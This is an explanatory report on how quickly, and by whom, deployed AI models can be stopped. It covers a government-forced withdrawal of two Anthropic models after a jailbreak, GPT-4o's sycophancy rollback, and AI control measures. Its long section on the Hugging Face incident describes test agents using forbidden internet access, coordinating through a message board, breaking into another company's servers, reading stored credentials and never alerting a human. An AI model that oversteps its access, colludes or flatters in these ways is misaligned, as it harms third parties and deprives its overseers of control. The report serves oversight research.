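# Who can stop a deployed frontier AI model, and how quickly

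## What it means to stop a deployed AI model

Deployment makes an AI model available for use outside its developer's tests. Stopping a deployed model means ending that use, in some places or everywhere. How hard this is depends mostly on who has the model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can turn the service off, but no one can turn off every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In many cases, the developer, the companies that rent out computers, governments and the operators of individual copies can each stop part of a model's use. In June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a government order led the company to disable two of its models for all customers.

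### Weights, inference and three forms of deployment

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference. For example, a model runs inference when it writes a travel itinerary for a user, and again each time it responds to a request to change the hotel.

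Training a model takes far more hardware than running it, which is called inference. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the top freely downloadable models take up about one terabyte and fit on an external hard drive. So if they had the weights, a great many people could run a model that only a handful of companies could have trained. A ban on further training does not stop anyone from running a model that already exists, so Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat restricting training and restricting inference as separate capacities. A halt means stopping inference by a given model in a given set of places, temporarily or permanently.

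A stored copy of a model is a file on a disk, and a running copy is that file loaded into the memory of chips and answering requests. A popular model runs as many copies at once, each of which can serve many users. A halt ends the running copies, but someone can start new ones from any stored copy that remains.

Deployment takes three forms. The developer of a hosted model, or a cloud company under contract with the developer, keeps the weights, and users reach the model over a network. When a student types a question into ChatGPT on a phone, the phone sends the text to a data centre and receives text back, but never receives the weights.

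A self-hosted model runs on hardware that the user chooses and controls. A clinic might download DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), and run it on its own server so that patient records stay in the building. If DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made the model, closed, the clinic's copy would keep working.

An agent is a model in a software loop with tools, memory and credentials, so that it acts over many steps without a person directing each one. A small firm might give an agent its mailbox and a payment card and have it book staff travel overnight. The model can be hosted or self-hosted. In both cases, stopping the agent involves more than stopping the model, because the loop runs on its own computer and the agent holds working passwords.

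The *International AI Safety Report 2026* arranges access to models on a scale, from models that no outsider can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to weights, data and code that anyone may download and modify. A provider can halt a model as long as every request passes through machines it can turn off, but it loses that control once others download the model and can run it themselves.

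### From slowing a model to deleting it

People use "shutdown" for several quite different acts. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response plan for AI developers, includes an early list of them, from blocking one user to destroying the model.

Throttling is among the mildest ways to restrict a deployed model. The model still runs, but the provider caps prompts per hour, the number of users, or the number of applications that others may build on it. Because a cap disrupts most customers very little, a provider can impose one on weak evidence, while it is still working out what has gone wrong.

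A provider can also suspend only some users, either by blocking the accounts it suspects or by serving only an approved list. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company restricts prompts for everyone except pre-approved customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services. A suspension is a cutoff when the provider excludes whole countries or nationalities and keeps serving everyone else. None of these measures is a halt, because inference continues.

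Withdrawing a model means no longer serving it to anyone. For a hosted model, this ends public inference, although the developer may still run the model internally. O'Brien and colleagues add that a withdrawal may also have to include earlier versions if nobody can tell whether reverting to one would fix the fault. Withdrawals also differ in speed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls on running models, describes escalating steps a provider can take, from limiting the rate of use to suspending a customer, retiring a model version and terminating the platform. Retirement follows a published timetable with notice to customers, so it suits an ageing product better than an emergency.

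After a developer withdraws a model, the weights still exist, so the developer can restore the service if the alarm turns out to be false. Deleting every copy of the weights would remove that option, but this is difficult because ordinary training spreads many copies across different machines and saves numerous intermediate versions. Barnett concludes that even a developer who had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to anyone else, and calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Open-weight models "come with no undo button" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026), since the developer cannot delete the copies that other people have saved. Hosting sites can take the file down, which deters casual users but leaves those copies in place.

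Stopping a model does not undo what it has already done. If the travel agent in the example above has bought forty wrong tickets, somebody still has to call the airline to try to recover the money after its model is switched off. A halt also may not last. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals with loss of control, meaning situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It separates containing a system from neutralising it, because the original situation returns if containment is lifted too early.

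### Time to halt

The time to halt runs from the start of the problem to a confirmed halt. It is a sum of six parts:

time to halt = detection + attribution + decision + order + execution + confirmation

The durations below are invented, to show how the sum behaves for a hosted model that someone is misusing.

| Stage | What has to happen | Invented duration |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that something is wrong | 10 days |
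| Attribution | Investigators trace it to a particular model | 12 hours |
| Decision | Someone with the power to stop the model resolves to do so | 6 hours |
| Order | The instruction reaches the people who can carry it out | 1 hour |
| Execution | They switch the model off | 5 minutes |
| Confirmation | They check that no copy is still running | 55 minutes |
| Total | | 10 days 20 hours |

The switch takes five minutes, about 1/3,000 of the total time. Halving the time it takes to notice the problem would save five days, compared with five minutes for making the switch instant. If the misuse consists of 1,000 harmful requests an hour, about 259,000 go through before anyone uses the switch and another 83 while it works. A developer that advertises a five-minute shutdown therefore tells customers very little about how long a problem would last.

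The stages need not be so separate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers for failures that unfold quickly and manual ones for problems that no preset threshold covers. Gruetzemacher similarly argues for circuit breakers, automatic interventions that are set up in advance and easy to reset, modeled on the rules that halt stock trading when the market falls. With an automatic trigger, all the stages before execution can take seconds. But the trigger responds only to what its designers thought to measure, and it will sometimes fire when nothing is wrong. A false alarm is tolerable if it causes a brief pause, but much less so if it cuts off a hospital's access to the model.

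Confirmation looks like a formality in the table because the hypothetical model is hosted, so its operator can inspect its own machines. If people have downloaded copies of a model, no one may be able to confirm that the last copy has stopped. The confirmation time, and therefore the total time to stop the model, is then unknown.

### Reach

A quick halt can still miss copies. Reach is the share of all running copies, or of all uses, that a given actor can stop:

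reach = running copies the actor can stop ÷ all running copies

The two ways of counting can give very different answers. In another invented case, a provider runs 100 copies that serve 5,000 people each, and 100 hobbyists each run one copy for themselves. The provider's reach is 50 per cent by copies and 99.98 per cent by people served. If the fault is bad medical advice, the second figure is the useful one, because withdrawing the hosted model protects nearly everybody. If the fault is that the model can help to design a pathogen, the number of people served is the wrong measure, because a single remaining copy with a determined owner may be enough to cause the harm.

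For open-weight models, the total number of running copies is often a guess. A host can count downloads from its own site, but it cannot tell who passed the file on or who is running it today. Ansari observes that a model on a consumer machine with no network supervisor has no shared monitoring.

### When one layer is enough

A running model depends on resources such as a service, a data centre, chips, a network connection and credentials. Each of these, together with whoever controls it, is a layer. A layer can stop the model on its own only if every running copy depends on it and no copy can switch to a substitute.

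An invented example shows why the test needs both halves. A developer runs 999 copies of a model, 600 at cloud A and 399 at cloud B. Neither cloud can start the model without keys that the developer holds. One engineer downloaded the weights during a brief public release and runs a single copy on her own machine.

| Actor | Copies it can stop | Reach | Why it cannot enforce a halt alone |
|---|---|---|---|
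| Developer | 999 | 99.9% | The engineer's copy does not need the developer's keys |
| Cloud A | 600 | 60% | Cloud B's copies keep running, and the developer can start more there |
| Cloud B | 399 | 39.9% | Cloud A's copies keep running, and the developer can start more there |
| Engineer | 1 | 0.1% | She has no control over the clouds |

Even acting together, the three companies can stop only 999 of the 1,000 copies. That is not enough, because the engineer still has the file. She can rent machines from a third cloud and turn the one remaining copy into fifty, even after the companies have done everything right.

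Without the download, the developer passes the test, because every running copy needs its keys and nobody else has usable weights. If all 999 copies then move to cloud A, cloud A's reach rises to 100 per cent, but it still fails because the developer has the weights in storage and can start again at cloud B. Cloud A can only impose a pause, which lasts until the developer decides to move the model and completes the move. That pause may be worth having, especially if it gives investigators time to find out what went wrong.

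The test applies to a layer that a particular actor controls. This rules out some answers, such as electricity, because no one controls the world's whole supply and a diesel generator can replace the grid. Every copy does need electricity, and Gruetzemacher lists power, data centres, networks, production and robots among the kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system needs to operate at global scale. With chips, the more practical problem is finding them. Barnett and colleagues judge it relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems that stay inside data centres, but are unsure whether shutdown is technically feasible at all once a system has spread widely across personal computers.

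### Means, authority and willingness

Passing the test gives an actor the technical means to stop a model. The actor also needs legal authority or an order from someone else, and it has to be willing. An actor can easily have one of these without the others. Cloud A can cut the power to a rack of machines within minutes, but its contract with the developer may forbid it, and it may be unwilling to lose the business. A government may have the authority to order a halt but no access to the machines. Its authority also usually ends at its border, while the weights can be sent abroad as an ordinary file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest for this reason.

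Companies can settle some questions of authority in advance. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers write throttling, suspension and shutdown into their contracts, so that customers know these may happen. It is harder to ensure that developers are willing to act, because pulling a model breaks customers' applications and may send those customers to a less cautious competitor. O'Brien and colleagues therefore think that developers may need regulation, industry standards or financial incentives.

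Much of the writing on shutdown assumes that whoever controls the off-switch is willing to use it, which is when the switch is most useful. Ansari rates the provider's off-switch as available today, then assesses it against twelve kinds of adversary: a developer, a deployer, a user and someone who retrains the model, each at three levels of resources. Ansari finds it adequate against two of them, partly adequate against five, inadequate against two and not applicable to the other three. None of the twenty controls in the survey is adequate when a state with large resources runs the model.

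In other cases, a government wants to stop a model but lacks the means. Barnett and colleagues argue that governments would have to develop the means before they need them, starting with a record of where the chips are, because the longer they wait, the more chips they will have to find.

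## How a developer switches off a model it hosts

A developer that hosts a model can block a user's request at several points before it reaches the weights. Some of these blocks affect one customer and others affect everyone.

### The path of a request

An app such as Claude or ChatGPT, or a customer's own program, sends a request through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program use another). The developer's service checks who sent the request and looks up the model it names. A router then passes the text to one of many servers that each hold a copy of that model in memory. The server generates the answer piece by piece and sends it back.

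The developer checks who is making a request through accounts and API keys. A key is a long password that identifies a customer's program. If the developer revokes it, that customer's requests fail, while everyone else's continue. The developer can also leave the key valid and withdraw its permission to use one particular model. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had revoked a global telecom company's access to Mythos, its most capable model, before the wider shutdown of June 2026. Every other approved customer could still use the model after that cutoff.

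A faulty account rule can also make a model unavailable by accident. On 17 July 2026, Anthropic's service wrongly began requiring prepaid usage credits for its Fable 5 model, and users could no longer select it. Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026), a log of the fault, shows that Anthropic applied a fix 16 minutes after it began investigating and closed the incident after 71 minutes. Anthropic warned users that they might have to relaunch their apps to get the model back.

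The developer can also remove the model's name from the list of available models. Every API request specifies a model by name, for example claude-fable-5, so new requests for a removed model fail, whoever sends them. Scheduled retirements have the same effect. According to Claude Marketplaces' weekly newsletter *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026), API calls to two older Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, were due to start failing on 15 June 2026.

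A developer can offer one set of weights under several names. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. If Anthropic had removed only the name Fable 5, the same model would have kept answering Mythos 5 customers.

Staff can change the router's settings to steer requests away from a faulty group of servers, or to send them to a different model while customers keep using the same model name. An update, or its reversal, can therefore reach customers who have changed nothing on their side. The old model may stay loaded but idle on its servers until staff unload it.

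Fallback means answering with another model when the requested one is unavailable. The substitute may be an earlier version of the same model, if the developer has kept one without the fault. Anthropic also uses fallback for single requests. When an automated check blocks a message to a Fable model, the Claude apps usually rerun it on a less capable Opus model and label the answer to show the switch, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Programs that use the API get no substitute unless their owners have set one up. If a developer handled the loss of a whole model the same way, a person chatting might notice only a weaker answer, while a company's unattended program could stop working.

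Blocking new requests does not stop the ones already accepted. A chat answer usually finishes within a minute or so, but a customer may have queued 50,000 documents for processing overnight. The developer can let such jobs finish, which keeps the model running for hours after its official withdrawal, or cancel them and lose the unfinished work.

Internal copies are usually the last to stop, if they stop at all. Developers use their own models to write code, test safeguards and help train other models, and withdrawing a model from the public may not cut off staff access.

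### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Two days later, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models through the cloud, warned the US government about a jailbreak (a way to get around a model's safeguards). Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered the finding minor, but the government treated it as a threat to national security.

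Several news outlets reported that the government then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source said the call came at 1 pm US Eastern Time (ET) on Friday 12 June, with no details of the threat. A source familiar with the company also gave Fortune (2026) the 90-minute figure. *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026), a longform.social repost of a summary of New York Times reporting, gives it as "less than 90 minutes". These reports seem to rely on people at or close to Anthropic, which mentioned no deadline in either of its public accounts. An administration official, however, told Axios that officials had already spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model.

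The two versions are compatible, since a deadline may have followed the failed talks. Either way, stopping the models took longer than 90 minutes. A deadline set at 1 pm would have expired at 2:30 pm, and both models were still available hours later.

The written order arrived at 5:21 pm ET. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed it came from the Commerce Department, using its powers over exports. The order barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. As written, it was a cutoff, because American citizens could have kept using both models.

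The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. A service can estimate a user's country from the network address, but that does not distinguish a French citizen in Boston from her American neighbour. Anthropic therefore withdrew both models from everyone. All its other models stayed available.

The government apparently expected this. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that the letter would in effect force the models offline and called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

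Two public records help to time what followed. The first is Anthropic's notice that it had suspended both models. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026), a copy on a monitoring site, dates the notice to 12:50 am on 13 June. IsDown (2026), a similar site, labels that time as UTC, which makes it 8:50 pm ET on 12 June. The second is a log kept by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), whose script sent the word "hi" to Fable 5 through the API about once a minute and recorded the result.

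| Time on 12 June (ET) | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order | 0 |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts the suspension notice | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 in Claude's web app and its coding tool | 3 h 40 min |
| 9:58 pm | Willison's script gets its last answer | 4 h 37 min |
| 9:59 pm | The script's next request fails | 4 h 38 min |

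The measurement is precise to about a minute, but it covers only one account. Other customers may have lost access earlier or later, so the figure of 4 hours 38 minutes does not measure when the last copy stopped serving the public. The figure is consistent with Axios' report that users had lost Fable by about 10 pm. The script sent only very short requests, so the measurement does not cover what happened to long jobs already under way.

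Willison kept access for 69 minutes after Anthropic posted the suspension notice. Anthropic may have posted the notice before starting the switch-off, or the change may have reached accounts in stages, but the public record doesn't show which. In the same period, Anthropic also had to involve the companies that resell its models. By 9:26 pm, Amazon's cloud service was telling customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

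It is also unclear how much of the first three and a half hours was technical work. Amodei and other Anthropic officials were still talking to the administration after learning of the export rules, and the company had to work out what the order required. Some of the 4 hours 38 minutes was therefore probably spent on the decision stage of the halt rather than on carrying it out.

Anthropic apparently withdrew the model's name and left Willison's account alone. His test ended with a 404 error, the standard web code for something the server cannot find, along with a message that Fable 5 was not available and a recommendation to use Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A revoked key would normally produce a different error. The API did not switch him to Opus 4.8 automatically, so any program that requested Fable 5 by name failed until someone changed the request or a fallback took over.

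Some early Mythos users reportedly kept access after 12 June, but these reports may refer to an earlier Mythos model that Anthropic had given to selected organisations before it released Mythos 5. The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said that access to all its other models would continue. Continued use of the earlier model would therefore not show that the withdrawal had failed. None of the published accounts from Anthropic, Axios or Fortune confirms that anyone kept access to Mythos 5.

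Restoring the models took much longer than stopping them. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The US official told Axios that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged the first changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. The final classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, by Anthropic's count, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

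Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a first group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. On 1 July, more than 18 days after Willison's script failed, Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services. The cloud companies were to follow as quickly as possible.

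### Withdrawals that developers chose

Companies have also pulled models, or parts of a service, without any government order. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the chatbot sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving.

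OpenAI first tried to reduce the worst of the flattery quickly while leaving the new model in place. Late on Sunday night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider adds to each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took around 24 hours. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first. Paying subscribers were still waiting when chief executive Sam Altman announced this on Tuesday.

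So for part of those 24 hours, the public was using two versions of GPT-4o. That was tolerable when the problem was sycophancy, and it let OpenAI keep ChatGPT open. If a model were helping people make weapons, a staged rollback would leave the dangerous version available to a shrinking but still large group, so the developer would do better to withdraw it before restoring the old one.

In July 2025, xAI withdrew part of a service without replacing it. Its chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, had begun to praise Hitler and produce antisemitic replies. According to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the cause was an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July that added outdated instructions to the bot, including one that encouraged it not to fear offending "people who are politically correct".

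The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot's replies on X at around 3 pm the next day. Staff had noticed the problem that morning, so at least three hours passed before the pause. They spent some of that time removing instructions one by one to find out which were responsible. They could have paused the bot first, since switching off its replies did not require knowing the cause. xAI's other Grok services kept running.

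A developer may also need to roll back the software that runs a model if that software has a fault, even when the weights are sound. In August 2025, an update to Anthropic's inference software made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours, Willison reported at the time, citing the company's notice. Anthropic reversed the update for Opus 4.1. Switching users to the older Opus 4.0 would not have avoided the fault, because that model had the same problem, which Anthropic discovered later and began to roll back separately.

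### Why execution takes minutes to hours

A developer can take seconds to change the setting that makes a model available. The change then has to reach every router and server that keeps its own copy of the settings, in data centres on several continents. Apps may still list the model until users reload them, but requests for it will fail once the servers have the new setting. Jobs in progress have to finish or be terminated, and cloud partners have to make the same change in their own systems.

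Replacing a model is slower than withdrawing it, because the replacement needs chips. An invented example shows the difference. A provider runs a model on 1,000 servers. To withdraw it, staff send one new setting to the routers, and within five minutes they all refuse the model's name. To restore the previous version without interrupting service, staff load the older weights onto 50 servers at a time, which takes ten minutes, and watch each batch for an hour before starting the next:

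20 batches × 70 minutes = 1,400 minutes, or 23 hours 20 minutes

The provider could switch all 1,000 servers together in ten minutes, but nobody would get an answer during that time, and any mistake in the procedure would affect every user at once. OpenAI gave a similar reason for taking 24 hours, saying it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

Withdrawing a model without replacing it creates another problem, because its users go elsewhere. On the night of 12 June, IsDown listed raised error rates on Opus 4.8 from 10:03 pm ET (02:03 UTC), four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5. Users moving to Opus 4.8, the recommended substitute, may have overloaded it. The timing is only suggestive, because Anthropic's models had raised error rates on most days that week. Still, a developer planning for a sudden withdrawal has reason to keep spare capacity for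 the model that will take over.

### Why the weights survive

All these measures change who can reach a model or which software answers them, and they leave the stored weights untouched. The developer has reasons to keep the weights, because the alarm may be false, investigators need the model to reproduce the fault, and engineers need it to test a repair. While Fable 5 was offline, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its old and new safeguards, which suggests the model was still running somewhere the public couldn't reach.

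Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after the government lifted the controls, and did not need to retrain it. A halt this easy to reverse lasts only as long as the developer, or whoever has authority over the developer, wants. Customers can confirm that their own requests fail, as Willison did, but they cannot check whether the company still runs the model internally.

The change a developer must make before a model returns depends on where the fault was. xAI deleted the added instructions, and Anthropic put a new classifier in front of Fable 5. GPT-4o's sycophancy came from training and was therefore in the weights, so OpenAI went back to an older version of them. It could do this because that version had been in service only days before and OpenAI had kept it. If the first release of a new model is faulty, the developer has no earlier version to restore and can offer only a different model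 or none.

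## Detecting the problem and deciding to stop

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice that something was wrong until 19 July. It began stopping the agents five and a half hours later. A faster way to stop them would not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack was over before OpenAI knew there was a problem.

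No customer was using the agents. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs tests like this before a release to decide which safeguards a model needs, and it had turned off many of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could also use in a more restricted form.

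METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them cooperated through an improvised message board they had found, and about 700 of those joined the attack. In a summary for Redwood with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said METR's figure for the number of agents was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

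The investigators did not examine how OpenAI responded. The times below therefore come mainly from OpenAI's own technical report on the incident.

### Eight weeks of warnings

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event | Relative to the first stop |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | About 54 days before |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue | 22 days before |
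| 5 July, 19:50 | Staff open a security incident after agents overload an internal service | 13 days 22 hours before |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | 12 days before |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | 11 days 18 hours before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain confidential data from a Hugging Face server | 8 days 13 hours before |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends | 6 days before |
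| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it | 3 days before |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity | 5 hours 34 minutes before |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs | 0 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack on Hugging Face | 1 day after |

The two companies date the start of the attack differently. Hugging Face says it began on 9 July, according to a timeline in Fortune (2026), while OpenAI puts the break-in to the production servers on 11 July. Either way, the attack was over before OpenAI noticed it.

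After the agents got back online on 8 July, OpenAI took 11 days 12 hours to notice and another 5 hours 34 minutes to begin stopping them. Detection took 98 per cent of that time. The delay after detection still mattered, because during it the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security-monitoring tool.

If the count starts on 27 June, much of the 22 days that followed looks like a failure to decide. By that date, a tool had detected suspicious activity and responders had traced it to a particular test, so the detection and attribution stages were complete. In early July, OpenAI closed the route the agents were using and they found another, so the 22 days were not one continuous problem.

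### Why the tests went on

On 27 June, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's report does not give their reasons. Because agents are supposed to hack in ExploitGym, the staff may have taken an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working as intended.

Staff did more in early July, when they took the affected service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weakness they had found and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Gruetzemacher's warning about lifting containment too early fits this case well, because OpenAI had repaired one weakness without understanding that the agents were cooperating and looking for others.

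According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not understand their significance. The company concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

The agents could also have given a warning. Some recognised the attack as wrong and refused to join. None alerted a human, as Casar (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, pointed out in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive. Casar also criticised the company for letting its tests continue after both the June and July alerts. OpenAI did let them continue in June, but in July it interrupted the tests and then restarted them.

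Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the weakness, removed the attacker and rebuilt the affected machines. Many of the agents' runs had also ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. But Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it, or whether a developer was hosting that model, so it had nobody to ask to stop it.

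OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies linked the break-in to the agents three days later, after OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends. OpenAI has not said whether that affected its response. Intruders also moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week".

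### What carries over to public models

A customer using GPT-5.6 Sol would probably not have caused the same events. OpenAI's public service has safeguards that the test lacked, including filters for dangerous requests and standing instructions to stay within bounds. After the incident, OpenAI designed and ran its own comparison, repeating the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

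The delays are more likely to carry over to a public model. Its developer also depends on several teams to watch it, and an on-call engineer may not know what another team saw a month earlier. In one respect, stopping should have been an easier decision in July than with a public model, because pausing a test disrupts no customers. Staff who hesitate to stop an experiment may hesitate longer if stopping would break thousands of companies' software.

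Public use may speed up detection when a fault is visible to users. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it appeared in their own conversations. If an agent quietly breaks into another company's servers, its user sees no such sign, and the victim sees an attack but can't identify the attacker.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes new procedures for training and test runs in which models use tools. Automated monitors watch these runs, and when they pick up something worrying, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

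Under the new rule, responders need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June staff apparently needed a reason to stop it. The June alert was not false, since agents were misusing an internal service, so a responder following the new rule should have paused the test. A responder could still dismiss such an alert as normal behaviour for a hacking test. OpenAI says it is defining severity levels for particular behaviours, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents, which would leave less to the judgement of whoever is on call.

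The alert of 19 July shows roughly how much time the rule could save. With a page at 12:03, responders would have had to pause the runs by 12:33 unless they could prove a false alarm. That is about five hours before they acted and more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. This assumes OpenAI would have graded the alert as severe, which is uncertain because it came from an ordinary security tool and concerned unusual use of credentials.

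The switch itself has also become faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If OpenAI meets its targets, the longest path from a monitor's first suspicion to a halt is:

30 minutes to alert + 30 minutes to decide + 35 seconds to execute = 60 minutes 35 seconds

Execution takes about 1 per cent of that total. The total leaves out the time before a monitor becomes suspicious, which has no upper limit and made up most of July's delay.

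Responders in July also struggled to find everything they needed to stop. They had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but OpenAI also records stopping training and inference related to that model on 25 July. On 29 July, staff found and shut down another version, which was little used. Confirming the wider halt took about ten days, and a central register of what is running should shorten that.

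The monitoring rule covers training and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model then in development, OpenAI extended the rule to all use with tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for whatever it covers. OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing that is, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

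### Who may stop a run

OpenAI lets the responders it pages end an experiment without waiting for an executive, who may be hard to reach on a Sunday. The company also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Separating the two decisions makes sense because a needless stop usually delays work by some hours, while the restart of 7 July gave the agents another chance.

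Release decisions go through a slower process. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The company can delay a launch until these groups have met, but it can't wait that long to stop an agent that has already left its test environment.

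Senior leaders still have to make the larger decisions. After the July incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. An on-call engineer could hardly order these pauses alone, given their cost and the number of teams affected.

Other developers need rules like these too. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, accept deadlines for serious incidents that vary with severity. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) describes these as deadlines for reporting to a regulator,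 so a company can meet them while the model keeps running.

### Would the new monitors have caught it?

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Since the agents first obtained confidential data there early on 11 July, the page would have come by early on 10 July, about nine days before the real alert. The monitors read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI already had monitors of this kind in July but did not run them on these tests.

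The estimate is weak evidence that the monitors would catch the next incident. After the attack, OpenAI used what it had learned to improve how its monitors detect the kinds of behaviour involved, and the estimate concerns that same attack. The improved monitors would probably detect that attack again, but this doesn't show how well they would detect a different one. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate alongside the estimate.

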